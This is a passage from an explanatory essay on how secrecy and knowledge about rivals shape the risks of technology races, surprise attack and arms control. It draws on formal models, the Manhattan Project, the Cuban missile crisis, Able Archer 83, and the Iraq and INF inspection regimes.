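The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one, but a government can hardly choose it, since it would have to avoid learning how good its own laboratories are. The comparison between private and public knowledge is more useful, and it depends mostly on decisiveness. Public knowledge is safer unless decisiveness is high. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge became safer at about $m = 6$, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

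An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two equal states each have $x = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, and losing is worth nothing ($\eta = 1$). Each has an even chance of winning and a payoff of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If one state cuts its safety to 0.3, it gains a performance lead of 0.2. With $m = 1$, its payoff falls to $0.3 \times 0.55$, or about 0.165, because it has accepted much more danger for a slightly better chance of winning. With $m = 10$, its payoff rises to $0.3 \times 0.88$, or about 0.264.

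In the next case, $m$ is still 10, but one state has a known lead, with $x = 1.5$ against the other's 1. If both start at $s = 0.5$, the leader is almost certain to win and its payoff is about 0.50. If it raises its safety to 0.7, it still wins 95% of the time and its payoff rises to 0.67. If the laggard instead cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.3 while the leader stays at 0.5, the laggard's payoff rises from 0.003 to 0.014, which is still tiny.

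These are single deviations, in which one state changes its safety and the other does nothing. They are not equilibria, where neither state can gain by changing again. With $\eta = 1$ and public capabilities, each state's best choice is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{m(1-P_i)},$$

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When $m = 1$, both states therefore choose full safety whatever the gap between them. When $m = 10$, the equilibrium depends heavily on the gap:

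| Leader's known advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| **0.5** | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| **1** | 0.90 | 0.11 | 18% |

Revealing capabilities is therefore a gamble in a highly decisive race. It makes the race safer if the states turn out to be far apart, but much more dangerous if they turn out to be close. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. Public knowledge then helps because a strong state no longer has to guess how strong its rival is.

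Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast when they would have a bomb. If that pattern holds for other technologies, openness would be safest early in a race and most dangerous near the end.

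The historical evidence for the model is thinner than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one example for each combination of public or private knowledge with a small or large gap:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. | The United States believed it was far behind in missiles and built them quickly. |
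| **Public** | After Sputnik, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite. | Most states far behind the nuclear powers accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. |

These examples illustrate the model more than they test it. South Africa had no close rival in a race for the same weapon. The missile example concerns how many missiles the United States built, which is weak evidence of whether it took fewer precautions. The United States also kept building after it learned that it was ahead, although the model predicts that it would relax.

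### When a state that is behind takes a gamble

In these models each state chooses its safety level once, but Stafford and colleagues let states wait. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it knows more. A state that is behind may catch up.

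A simplified calculation shows when such a state would rather gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. Losing costs it $e$, which measures enmity, and a disaster costs 1. If it deploys now, the attempt ends the race with probability $q$, either in victory or in disaster, and the probability of disaster is $d$. If the attempt fails harmlessly, it loses anyway. Gambling then costs $d + (1-q)e$ on average and waiting costs $e$, so gambling pays when

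$$qe > d.$$

If $d = 0.1$ and enmity is 0.8, the state gambles whenever $q$ is above 0.125. If enmity is only 0.15, $q$ has to be above 0.67. In the full model the laggard might also catch up, which gives it a reason to wait, but the result still depends on enmity multiplied by $q$. A laggard gambles when enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of working. It waits if it is too weak or the rivalry is only moderate.

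In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A capable and desperate laggard becomes more careful once it catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, found that close, highly decisive races were the most dangerous when capabilities were public. The results differ largely because, in the first model, catching up brings knowledge that makes the technology safer to use.

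Safety research can also make the race more dangerous in this model, because a small safety improvement can persuade states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone. In an example with enmity at 0.3, states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17%. Slightly above that level, a laggard may prefer to wait, and the overall danger of the race falls.

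The leader may be able to persuade the laggard not to pursue one kind of technology by sharing some of another kind, a bargain that *The IAEA Solution* models. This can work without perfect monitoring. But when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small, so both still need a fair idea of how far apart they are.

Stafford and colleagues assume that each state knows its position in the race, but a state that is ahead may gamble if it wrongly believes it is behind. In 1942 American scientists believed that they were behind Germany but had a good chance of building a bomb, and they regarded a German victory as a catastrophe. Those beliefs fit the conditions for a gamble, although the Germans were about to give up on building a bomb. The same mistake is possible in AI, where experts dispute the size of the American lead.

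### How far to trust the models

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capabilities as fixed, so a state that fears its rival can respond only by cutting safety. In 1942 the United States responded mainly by spending more. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the options of spending more and of staying out of the race, as Germany in effect did. They also assume that both sides agree on how decisive the race is. American and German scientists knew much the same physics in 1942, yet disagreed about whether anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. Even accurate reports on the other side's laboratories might not have settled the question.

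The models also assume a single prize that only one state can win. The United States built the atomic bomb first, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Houghton writes that American experts had not expected this before 1953, partly because the government had dismantled much of its atomic intelligence after the war. Spying probably saved the Soviets a year or two. A state that expects to get the technology soon after its rival has less reason to take a desperate gamble, unless it fears what the rival will do in the meantime. The models can represent this only roughly, by lowering enmity.

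Another assumption is that a disaster harms both sides equally. That would be true if the atmosphere caught fire, but the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed people living and working near the Soviet laboratory. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although the state in the lead then has no reason to deploy early just to stop a reckless rival. Governments may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies mind more, but find that a democracy racing a less careful rival would take less care itself.

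Finally, the models treat each state as a single agent with one set of beliefs and aims, but people within the Manhattan Project differed in both. Compton feared a German bomb without having seen any intelligence, Groves doubted British evidence that turned out to be right, and Rotblat left when most of his colleagues stayed. Stimson told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he described the race in the past tense. Yet in August 1945, nine months after the discovery at Strasbourg, *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* told the public that Germany had been "working feverishly" to develop the weapon.

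## Misreading a rival during a crisis

In a crisis, leaders may have only hours to judge what a rival intends, whereas American scientists had more than two years to discover that they were wrong about the German bomb. A wrong guess can start the war that leaders fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two states that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He gave the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

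### When fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

Suppose that peace costs a state nothing, striking first costs it 40 and being struck first costs it 100. If $p$ is the probability it gives to an attack by its rival, waiting costs $100p$ on average. Striking is the cheaper choice when

$$100p > 40,$$

which means when $p$ is above 40%. If striking first costs 90, the threshold rises to 90%.

The threshold for striking depends on the relative losses from two mistakes. In the first case, a state loses 40 by striking a rival that had no plan to attack, and an extra 60 by failing to strike one that did. In the second case the figures are 90 and 10, so the state needs to be almost sure that its rival plans to attack before striking.

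Vulnerable forces lower the threshold for striking first. A state that would lose its missiles in a surprise attack has much to gain by using them first, and so does a state that could destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground. If both sides' missiles would survive an attack, neither side gains much by striking first. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) points out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive.

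Secrecy raises $p$. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is planning an attack, and then sees the rival's bombers go on alert without explanation. Such an alert comes before nine attacks in ten, but it also happens a tenth of the time when no attack is planned. The probability of attack is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

If the state could inspect the bomber bases and would notice real preparations four times out of five, finding nothing would lower its estimate to about 17%. A secretive rival does not allow the inspection, so the estimate stays at 50%.

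| Cost of striking first | Threshold | Unexplained alert, no inspection (50%) | Unexplained alert, inspection finds nothing (17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | 40% | Strikes | Waits |
| **90** | 90% | Waits | Waits |

Schelling found that when two calculating states both know the basic risks, each side's fear of the other's fear either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain. Suppose each state knows that the other has a 20% chance of attacking by accident or out of madness, and each would strike first only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 40%. Neither strikes on purpose, and because both can see this, their fear doesn't grow. If one state's chance of a mad or accidental attack were 45%, its rival would strike, and the first state, expecting this, would try to strike sooner.

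A gradual spiral can develop when states rely on imperfect warning systems. An operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. A state that grows more afraid of a surprise will order its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives its rival a reason to do the same. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 5% plus a fraction $b$ of the other side's chance. Both settle at

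$$\frac{5\%}{1-b}.$$

The figure is 10% when $b = 0.5$ and 50% when $b = 0.9$. As $b$ rises between these values, both sides pass the 40% threshold at which a vulnerable state would attack deliberately.

Both rivals would be safer if they agreed to make their alarms less sensitive. But neither could check that the other had done so, because sensitivity depends partly on orders about how long to wait and how sure to be before acting. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system. He also thought a state with no plan for a surprise attack should want its rival to see for itself that none was planned.

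His approach changes what an observer should count. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. If it has 200, an attacker needs just over 200 to bring it below that number. If it has 400 the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. With larger forces on both sides, a few hidden missiles matter less. (The calculation assumes one warhead per missile, and a missile with several warheads can destroy more than one target.)

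### What Washington did not know about Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending large quantities of weapons to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had defeated an American-backed invasion the year before. On 29 August a U-2 photographed sites for anti-aircraft missiles. Three weeks later American intelligence agencies approved a special estimate of what might follow. According to *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, they concluded that the main purpose of the buildup was to protect Castro. They judged that putting medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give Moscow "considerable military advantage" but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely.

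The analysts understood why Moscow might want missiles in Cuba but doubted that it would risk American intervention. Their forecast therefore rested on a guess about what Soviet leaders expected Washington to do. According to the CIA (1964), Moscow had estimated that the risk of intervention was low. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* noted that the anti-aircraft missiles, once they worked, could prevent the detection of later developments. Fear of losing a U-2 to these missiles limited American flights over the island for about five weeks.

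On 14 October a U-2 photographed two areas in the mountains west of Havana that seemed to contain medium-range missiles in an early stage of deployment. Analysts counted 29 tents and 75 vehicles at the first, according to the CIA memorandum reproduced in Alpha History's *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba*. After more flights on 17 October, analysts identified eight launchers and sixteen missiles with a range of about 1,900 kilometres. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) advised that these "must be considered operational now".

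President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October while his forces prepared for air strikes and an invasion. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Soviet disclosures decades later showed how much Washington had missed:

| | What Washington believed in late October 1962 | What later evidence shows |
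|---|---|---|
| **Soviet troops in Cuba** | About 10,000 | About 42,000 |
| **Tactical nuclear warheads, for use on or near a battlefield** | Not confirmed, although analysts had seen a launcher that could fire them | About 100 |
| **Soviet submarines near Cuba** | Several, not known to carry nuclear weapons | Four, each with a nuclear torpedo |

These gaps would have mattered most in an invasion, which the American military chiefs favoured. The landing force would have met about four times as many Soviet troops as it expected, armed with nuclear weapons meant for use against it. Moscow had forbidden its commander in Cuba to fire these weapons without permission, but he might have fired them anyway under heavy bombing and perhaps without contact with Moscow. If a nuclear weapon had destroyed an American beachhead, Kennedy would have been under great pressure to respond with nuclear weapons.

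The tactical warheads could not deter an invasion because Washington did not know about them. Kennedy held back because he feared a Soviet move against Berlin and a war that neither government could control. The risk of such a war is close to what Schelling calls a threat that leaves something to chance. A general fear of escalation thus partly made up for the missing intelligence. It was a weak safeguard, since anyone who trusted the figure of 10,000 troops could argue that an invasion would be quick.

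The Soviet submarines created a danger that neither leader could see. American ships dropped small depth charges to make the submarines surface, and one crew thought it might be under attack. According to Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, only one officer's persistent opposition prevented a nuclear response. Washington had sent Moscow a description of its signals beforehand, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it.

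### Whether exposing Soviet weakness led to the missiles

Many historians think the end of the missile gap, which exposed Soviet weakness in 1961, helped cause the deployment in Cuba. From the island, medium-range missiles could reach American cities. According to the State Department, American analysts wrote during the crisis that the missiles would supplement the Soviet long-range force "in a significant way", partly because American early-warning radars did not cover launches from Cuba. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power, though he gave the defence of Cuba as his main aim.

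But Soviet leaders already knew about their inferiority. The exposure only changed what Washington knew, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. To show that it caused the deployment, a historian would need evidence that he would not have ordered it if the bluff had still worked. He had other reasons to act. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr write that he was reacting partly to intelligence reports that the Kennedy administration had considered a pre-emptive strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The large garrison and the tactical weapons are also best explained as protection for Castro, although the medium-range missiles did more for the strategic balance.

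The exposure probably contributed to the crisis, because it made a real weakness more urgent to fix. If so, better American intelligence helped cause the crisis by correcting an overestimate that had suited Khrushchev.

### How RYaN confirmed its own fears

In 1981 the KGB began RYaN, a programme named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise attack by the West. Soviet leaders were especially worried about the Pershing II, an American missile due to arrive in West Germany in late 1983. Hermann writes that it could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning. In Schelling's terms, it risked lowering Moscow's threshold for striking first.

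KGB headquarters told its stations abroad to look for signs of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his station had ignored the request until it became clear that Moscow was serious, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). In the summer of 1983 the station sent reports that he thought might have fed the alarm, although he never believed in the threat. Headquarters took such reports as evidence that its fears were justified.

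Reports that officers write to satisfy headquarters are poor evidence, because they arrive whether or not anyone is planning an attack. Suppose headquarters initially puts the chance of an attack at 5%, and wrongly assumes that each alarming report is three times as likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't. After three reports, its estimate rises to 59%. If the officers would have sent the reports anyway, the correct figure is still 5%.

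According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the KGB also used a computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. It put Soviet power in 1984 at 45% of American power. The model was meant to warn Soviet leaders when their relative strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified, though such an attack would have been closer to a preventive one.

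### Able Archer 83

Every autumn NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise took place in early November, two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In the script, which the National Security Archive (2016) published, NATO used a few nuclear weapons against an invasion by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, then many more when the first ones failed to stop it.

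The exercise differed from earlier ones in using new message formats and new procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British intelligence report reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025). Messages sent before the exercise also moved NATO forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert. Gordievsky said that KGB officers in Moscow had decided by March that the exercise would be excellent cover for a real attack.

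On 2 November Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on alert. American intelligence learned that each regiment had orders to arm a squadron, which could have meant at least 108 aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes. A later intercept indicated that Soviet air units in Poland had prepared for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, knew only about the first alert. He advised his commander to watch but not raise the readiness of American forces. In 1989 he wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

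After Perroots raised the matter, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board investigated, using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The evidence included the air alerts, Gordievsky's reports, shorter launch times for Soviet missile submarines and the end of the Soviet military's help with the harvest. The Board criticised two American estimates from 1984 for dismissing Soviet fears as propaganda, but conceded that its own confidence came partly from information that analysts did not have at the time.

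The Board also proposed that analysts judge each explanation by both how likely it is and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 propaganda might reasonably have seemed the most likely explanation, but mistaking real fear for propaganda could have led to war, while the opposite mistake would have done much less harm.

### The case that the danger was small

Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Soviet leaders never mistook NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise for a real attack or considered striking first. He draws on records from the East German secret police, the Czechoslovak foreign ministry and Russian state archives. Miles finds that RYaN, the Soviet program for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983. In July 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the United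 States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. In June 1983, as Soviet leader, he warned an American visitor that war could come through miscalculation. Miles lists several other historians, including Garthoff, who doubt that the world came close to war.

Some of the American evidence is also weaker than it first appears. In Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017), a reply to Jones points out that several of the alarming events he cited have no firm dates, and that the Board had heard, but not established, that American aircraft taxied out with dummy warheads. Two CIA officials who answered Perroots noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on a comparable alert. Gordievsky did not know about the air alert, and suspected that RYaN was partly a move in Soviet internal politics.

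The two sides are partly arguing about different people. Miles's documents are good evidence about Andropov and RYaN, but they come mostly from civilian and intelligence bodies, while the order for the alert in Poland came from the head of the Soviet air forces. In February 1984 a Soviet military journal published a complaint that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for real aggression. The American documents are much better evidence of what Soviet units did than of what their commanders thought. In a report that the National Security Archive released in 2025, the CIA admitted that it did not know how far the scare reflected real fear of imminent war.

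There is strong evidence that Soviet air units took unusual precautions, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders considered a first strike. The precautions would have become more dangerous if American forces had responded with their own alert, because Soviet officers were watching for one. The peaceful outcome does not show how large the risk was, a point Schelling made about crises in general by comparing them to surviving a round of Russian roulette.

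### What the hotline and the naval agreement could convey

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and he announced his final acceptance over Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It carried text by teletype, so each side could write in its own language and the other could translate carefully. A leader could use it to explain an event the other side could see before that side drew the wrong conclusion. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the scene.

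Leaders had little reason to believe reassurances sent over the hotline unless they could check them. Leaders also had to know that there was something to explain. Reagan could not have used the hotline to calm the Soviet alert during Able Archer, because he had not heard about it. According to Jones and colleagues, the president's daily intelligence brief did not mention the exercise or the Soviet response while the exercise was under way.

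Advance notice of exercises might have helped more, and by March 1984 some American officials thought giving it would be wise. Notice would have shown that an exercise was planned rather than improvised in a crisis. But it would not have ruled out what most worried the KGB, that NATO would use a scheduled exercise to hide an attack.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with the narrower problem of close encounters between American and Soviet ships, which had been following each other for years and had sometimes collided. It required captains to keep clear of each other, to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. The two navies also agreed to give notice of dangerous activities at sea and to meet every year to discuss incidents. A captain could therefore learn what a nearby ship was about to do, and could treat an aimed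 gun as a more serious sign than before. But the agreement did not require captains to reveal their orders or weapons, so an American captain above a Soviet submarine, as in 1962, would still not have known that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

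## The trade-off between transparency and security in arms control

If American officers could have searched the Soviet submarines near Cuba, they would have found the nuclear torpedoes, but they would also have learned a good deal about how to hunt Soviet submarines. When rivals negotiate over arms, the inspections that would reveal a weapon would often also reveal how to defeat it, which may explain why they so seldom agree.

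Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* begins with a puzzle like the one Fearon raised about war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, though two rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to the settlement that an arms race would lead to. The usual explanation for why they don't, that each expects the other to cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can end that suspicion by letting its rival inspect it. One still has to explain why states choose secrecy. Coe and Vaynman's answer is the transparency–security trade-off, the risk that inspectors will learn more than whether a state is complying.

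In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. But arms control is still rare compared with arming, which never stops, and most weapons have never come under any agreed limit.

### How much a deal must reveal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period, B can pay $k$ to try to build new weapons, and the attempt succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If B is closed to inspection, A has only its spies and satellites, and detects an attempt with probability $\tau_c$. If B is open, the probability rises to $\tau_o$. There are no false alarms. A can respond to B's arming with war, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms race, all of which the model treats as costly conflict.

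A deal saves the cost of conflict. Let $S$ be that saving, which A can offer B as a reward for restraint, and let $G$ be how much better off B would be with new weapons than in a conflict. B loses the reward if A detects the attempt. It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then learns of the new weapons. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B complies when

$$[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\tau]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

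The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The minimum transparency a deal needs, $\underline{\tau}$, is the lowest value of $\tau$ that satisfies the condition.

Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together, while conflict is worth 80 to A and 10 to B, so that $S$ is 10. New weapons would be worth 90 to B, which makes $G$ 80. An attempt to build them lowers B's payoff by 0.7 and succeeds one time in ten. The temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 80 − 0.7 = 7.3, so B must face a 73% chance of losing its reward of 10. B would lose the reward 10% of the time because the attempt succeeds, and the other 63% must come from detection. Since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, A must detect 70% of attempts. If the weapons were slower to build and an attempt succeeded only one time in twenty, A would need to detect only about 29%.

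### How much a state can safely reveal

Inspections may show A where B's forces are, what condition they are in, or which officers might join a coup. They therefore raise the value of conflict to A, written $W(\tau)$. B also has a way out of the deal, since it can expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth $R$. If peace is worth $T$ in total, both sides will keep to the deal only if

$$W(\tau) + R \le T.$$

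The highest value of $\tau$ that satisfies this condition is the maximum safe openness, $\overline{\tau}$.

In the example, B's attempt to arm openly would give it 90 one time in ten and 10 otherwise, minus the cost of 0.7, so $R$ is 17.3. A's value from conflict can therefore rise from 80 to 82.7 before A would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose A detects 20% of attempts without help, and each further ten percentage points of detection adds 0.9 to what A could gain from conflict. B can then safely allow 50% detection. Compliance needs 70%, so no level of inspection will do. If better-designed inspections gave away half as much, the safe limit would rise to 80%, and a deal would become possible. (Inspections also change how hard A can punish B. That raises the minimum by a few points here but does not alter the result.)

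| Detection without B's help | Minimum needed | Safe limit on openness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 70% | Does not matter | Deal without inspections |
| **20%** | 70% | 50% | No deal |
| **20%** | 70% | 80% | Deal with inspections |

If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, $W$ would stay at 80 and B could allow as much inspection as A wanted. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, A would be no worse off if B broke the deal than if there had been no deal. This adds a step to Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive attack, because a suspected state could always clear itself if allowing inspections were safe.

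The proof generously assumes that the only secret is whether B is arming, so both states know what each would gain from a conflict. Real rivals may disagree about who would win an arms race, and then they may see no saving to share from avoiding one. Coe and Vaynman also concede that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, since A might punish B even when B complied.

The size of the trade-off depends on what inspectors need to see and what else they would see nearby. Inspectors can check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs by visiting a few large plants that work slowly, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they would have to search many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspections also pose less of a security risk in a country where a free press already reports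 on the armed forces and civilian firms own the sites.

### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. A navy could hide a small excess in tonnage, but it would hardly matter. The limits held down spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan turned against them.

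The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Governments knew that inspections could work, because the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after 1919 and even the French admitted that this had been effective. Britain refused similar inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would discover how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

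This is good evidence that governments weighed what inspectors might see, but the British case does not fit the model neatly, because in the model the inspecting state exploits what it learns. British ministers wanted to hide the empty stores from possible enemies, but they worried largely about France, which Britain had promised to defend against Germany under the Locarno treaty of 1925. If French inspectors had seen the stores, France would have stopped believing the promise.

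Another explanation is that governments tried to limit offensive weapons but not defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman looked for this motive in the conference records and British cabinet papers and found little evidence that it was decisive. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

### Inspections in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The order, Resolution 687, put the burden of proof on Iraq and tied the end of economic sanctions to disarmament, as the Arms Control Association explains. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent in inspectors. Iraq destroyed its stocks but hid much of what it had done. It had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it hoped to restart them once sanctions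 ended. The United States invaded in 2003, largely because it believed the programmes still existed.

American spying could not have established whether Iraq was still building weapons. Iraq had hidden most of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American analysts therefore expected to find little evidence even if the work had continued.

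Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have threatened Saddam's life. His palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived in them. The security service that had concealed the weapons also guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents among the inspectors and reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. In recordings captured by American forces after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

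Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection, and there would have been no war. They reject the common objection that inspectors can never prove a negative, because the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, did. The team's success shows that enough transparency was physically possible. But it worked in a country under military occupation, which suggests how much a government might have to give up to provide that transparency.

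Other researchers explain Iraq's behaviour differently. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on the captured records, argues that Iraqi leaders held back mainly because they saw no prospect of reward. They feared that each new admission about past weapons would bring more punishment, and came to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". The study accepts that fears for the regime mattered, but mostly after 1998, when Washington had made clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that the leadership had trouble controlling its officials. Subordinates were afraid to disclose things that might anger Saddam, even when they had permission.

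These accounts weaken the claim that safer inspections would have been enough. In the model, A can always offer B a reward for compliance. If Saddam was right that Washington would never lift the sanctions, there was no reward, and even harmless inspections would have gained him little. Inspectors also returned in 2002, when there was no programme left to find, and the United States invaded anyway. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians of the war into two schools. One thinks the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons, including any that Iraq might pass to terrorists, while the other thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Proof of disarmament would have mattered much more to a government seeking security.

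The inspectors removed most of Iraq's banned weapons capabilities even without its full cooperation, as Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*. They were much less successful at convincing Washington that nothing was left.

### From the failed freeze to SALT I

Both superpowers recognised the trade-off early. In 1951 the CIA advised limiting any future inspections to protect American secrets, even though thorough inspections were the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance. In a 1959 proposal at the United Nations, the Soviet Union made a similar point about inspections carried out before disarmament was complete.

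In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The United States asked for extensive inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately had doubts about inspections too, since inspectors checking missile warheads might learn how the warheads were designed to get past defences. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks nevertheless produced an agreement, SALT I, without inspections. It limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them.

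Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the difference. But American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites since 1960, so their existence cannot explain the change after 1964, although the pictures did improve. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer another reason. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and long-range missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. American intelligence could find the sites but could not easily tell which rockets were weapons. By the end of the decade the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts told them apart without difficulty.

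The balance of forces had also changed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. By 1971 it had about seven times as many intercontinental missiles as in 1964. Better pictures, more recognisable missiles and a larger Soviet arsenal all improved the prospects for a deal over the same few years, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which mattered most.

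### How a sensor helped the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is better evidence, because the negotiators changed the inspections. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not keep count of them.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators objected that inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might study stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Some called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal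 factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked alike in their canisters. If inspectors opened every canister, they would learn far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would tolerate. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate. It measured only the second stage, where the missiles differed, so it could identify an SS-20 without revealing the details of an SS-25. Each side could permanently monitor the gate of one of the other's factories and inspect agreed sites at short notice, and the United States accepted that some cheating might escape notice.

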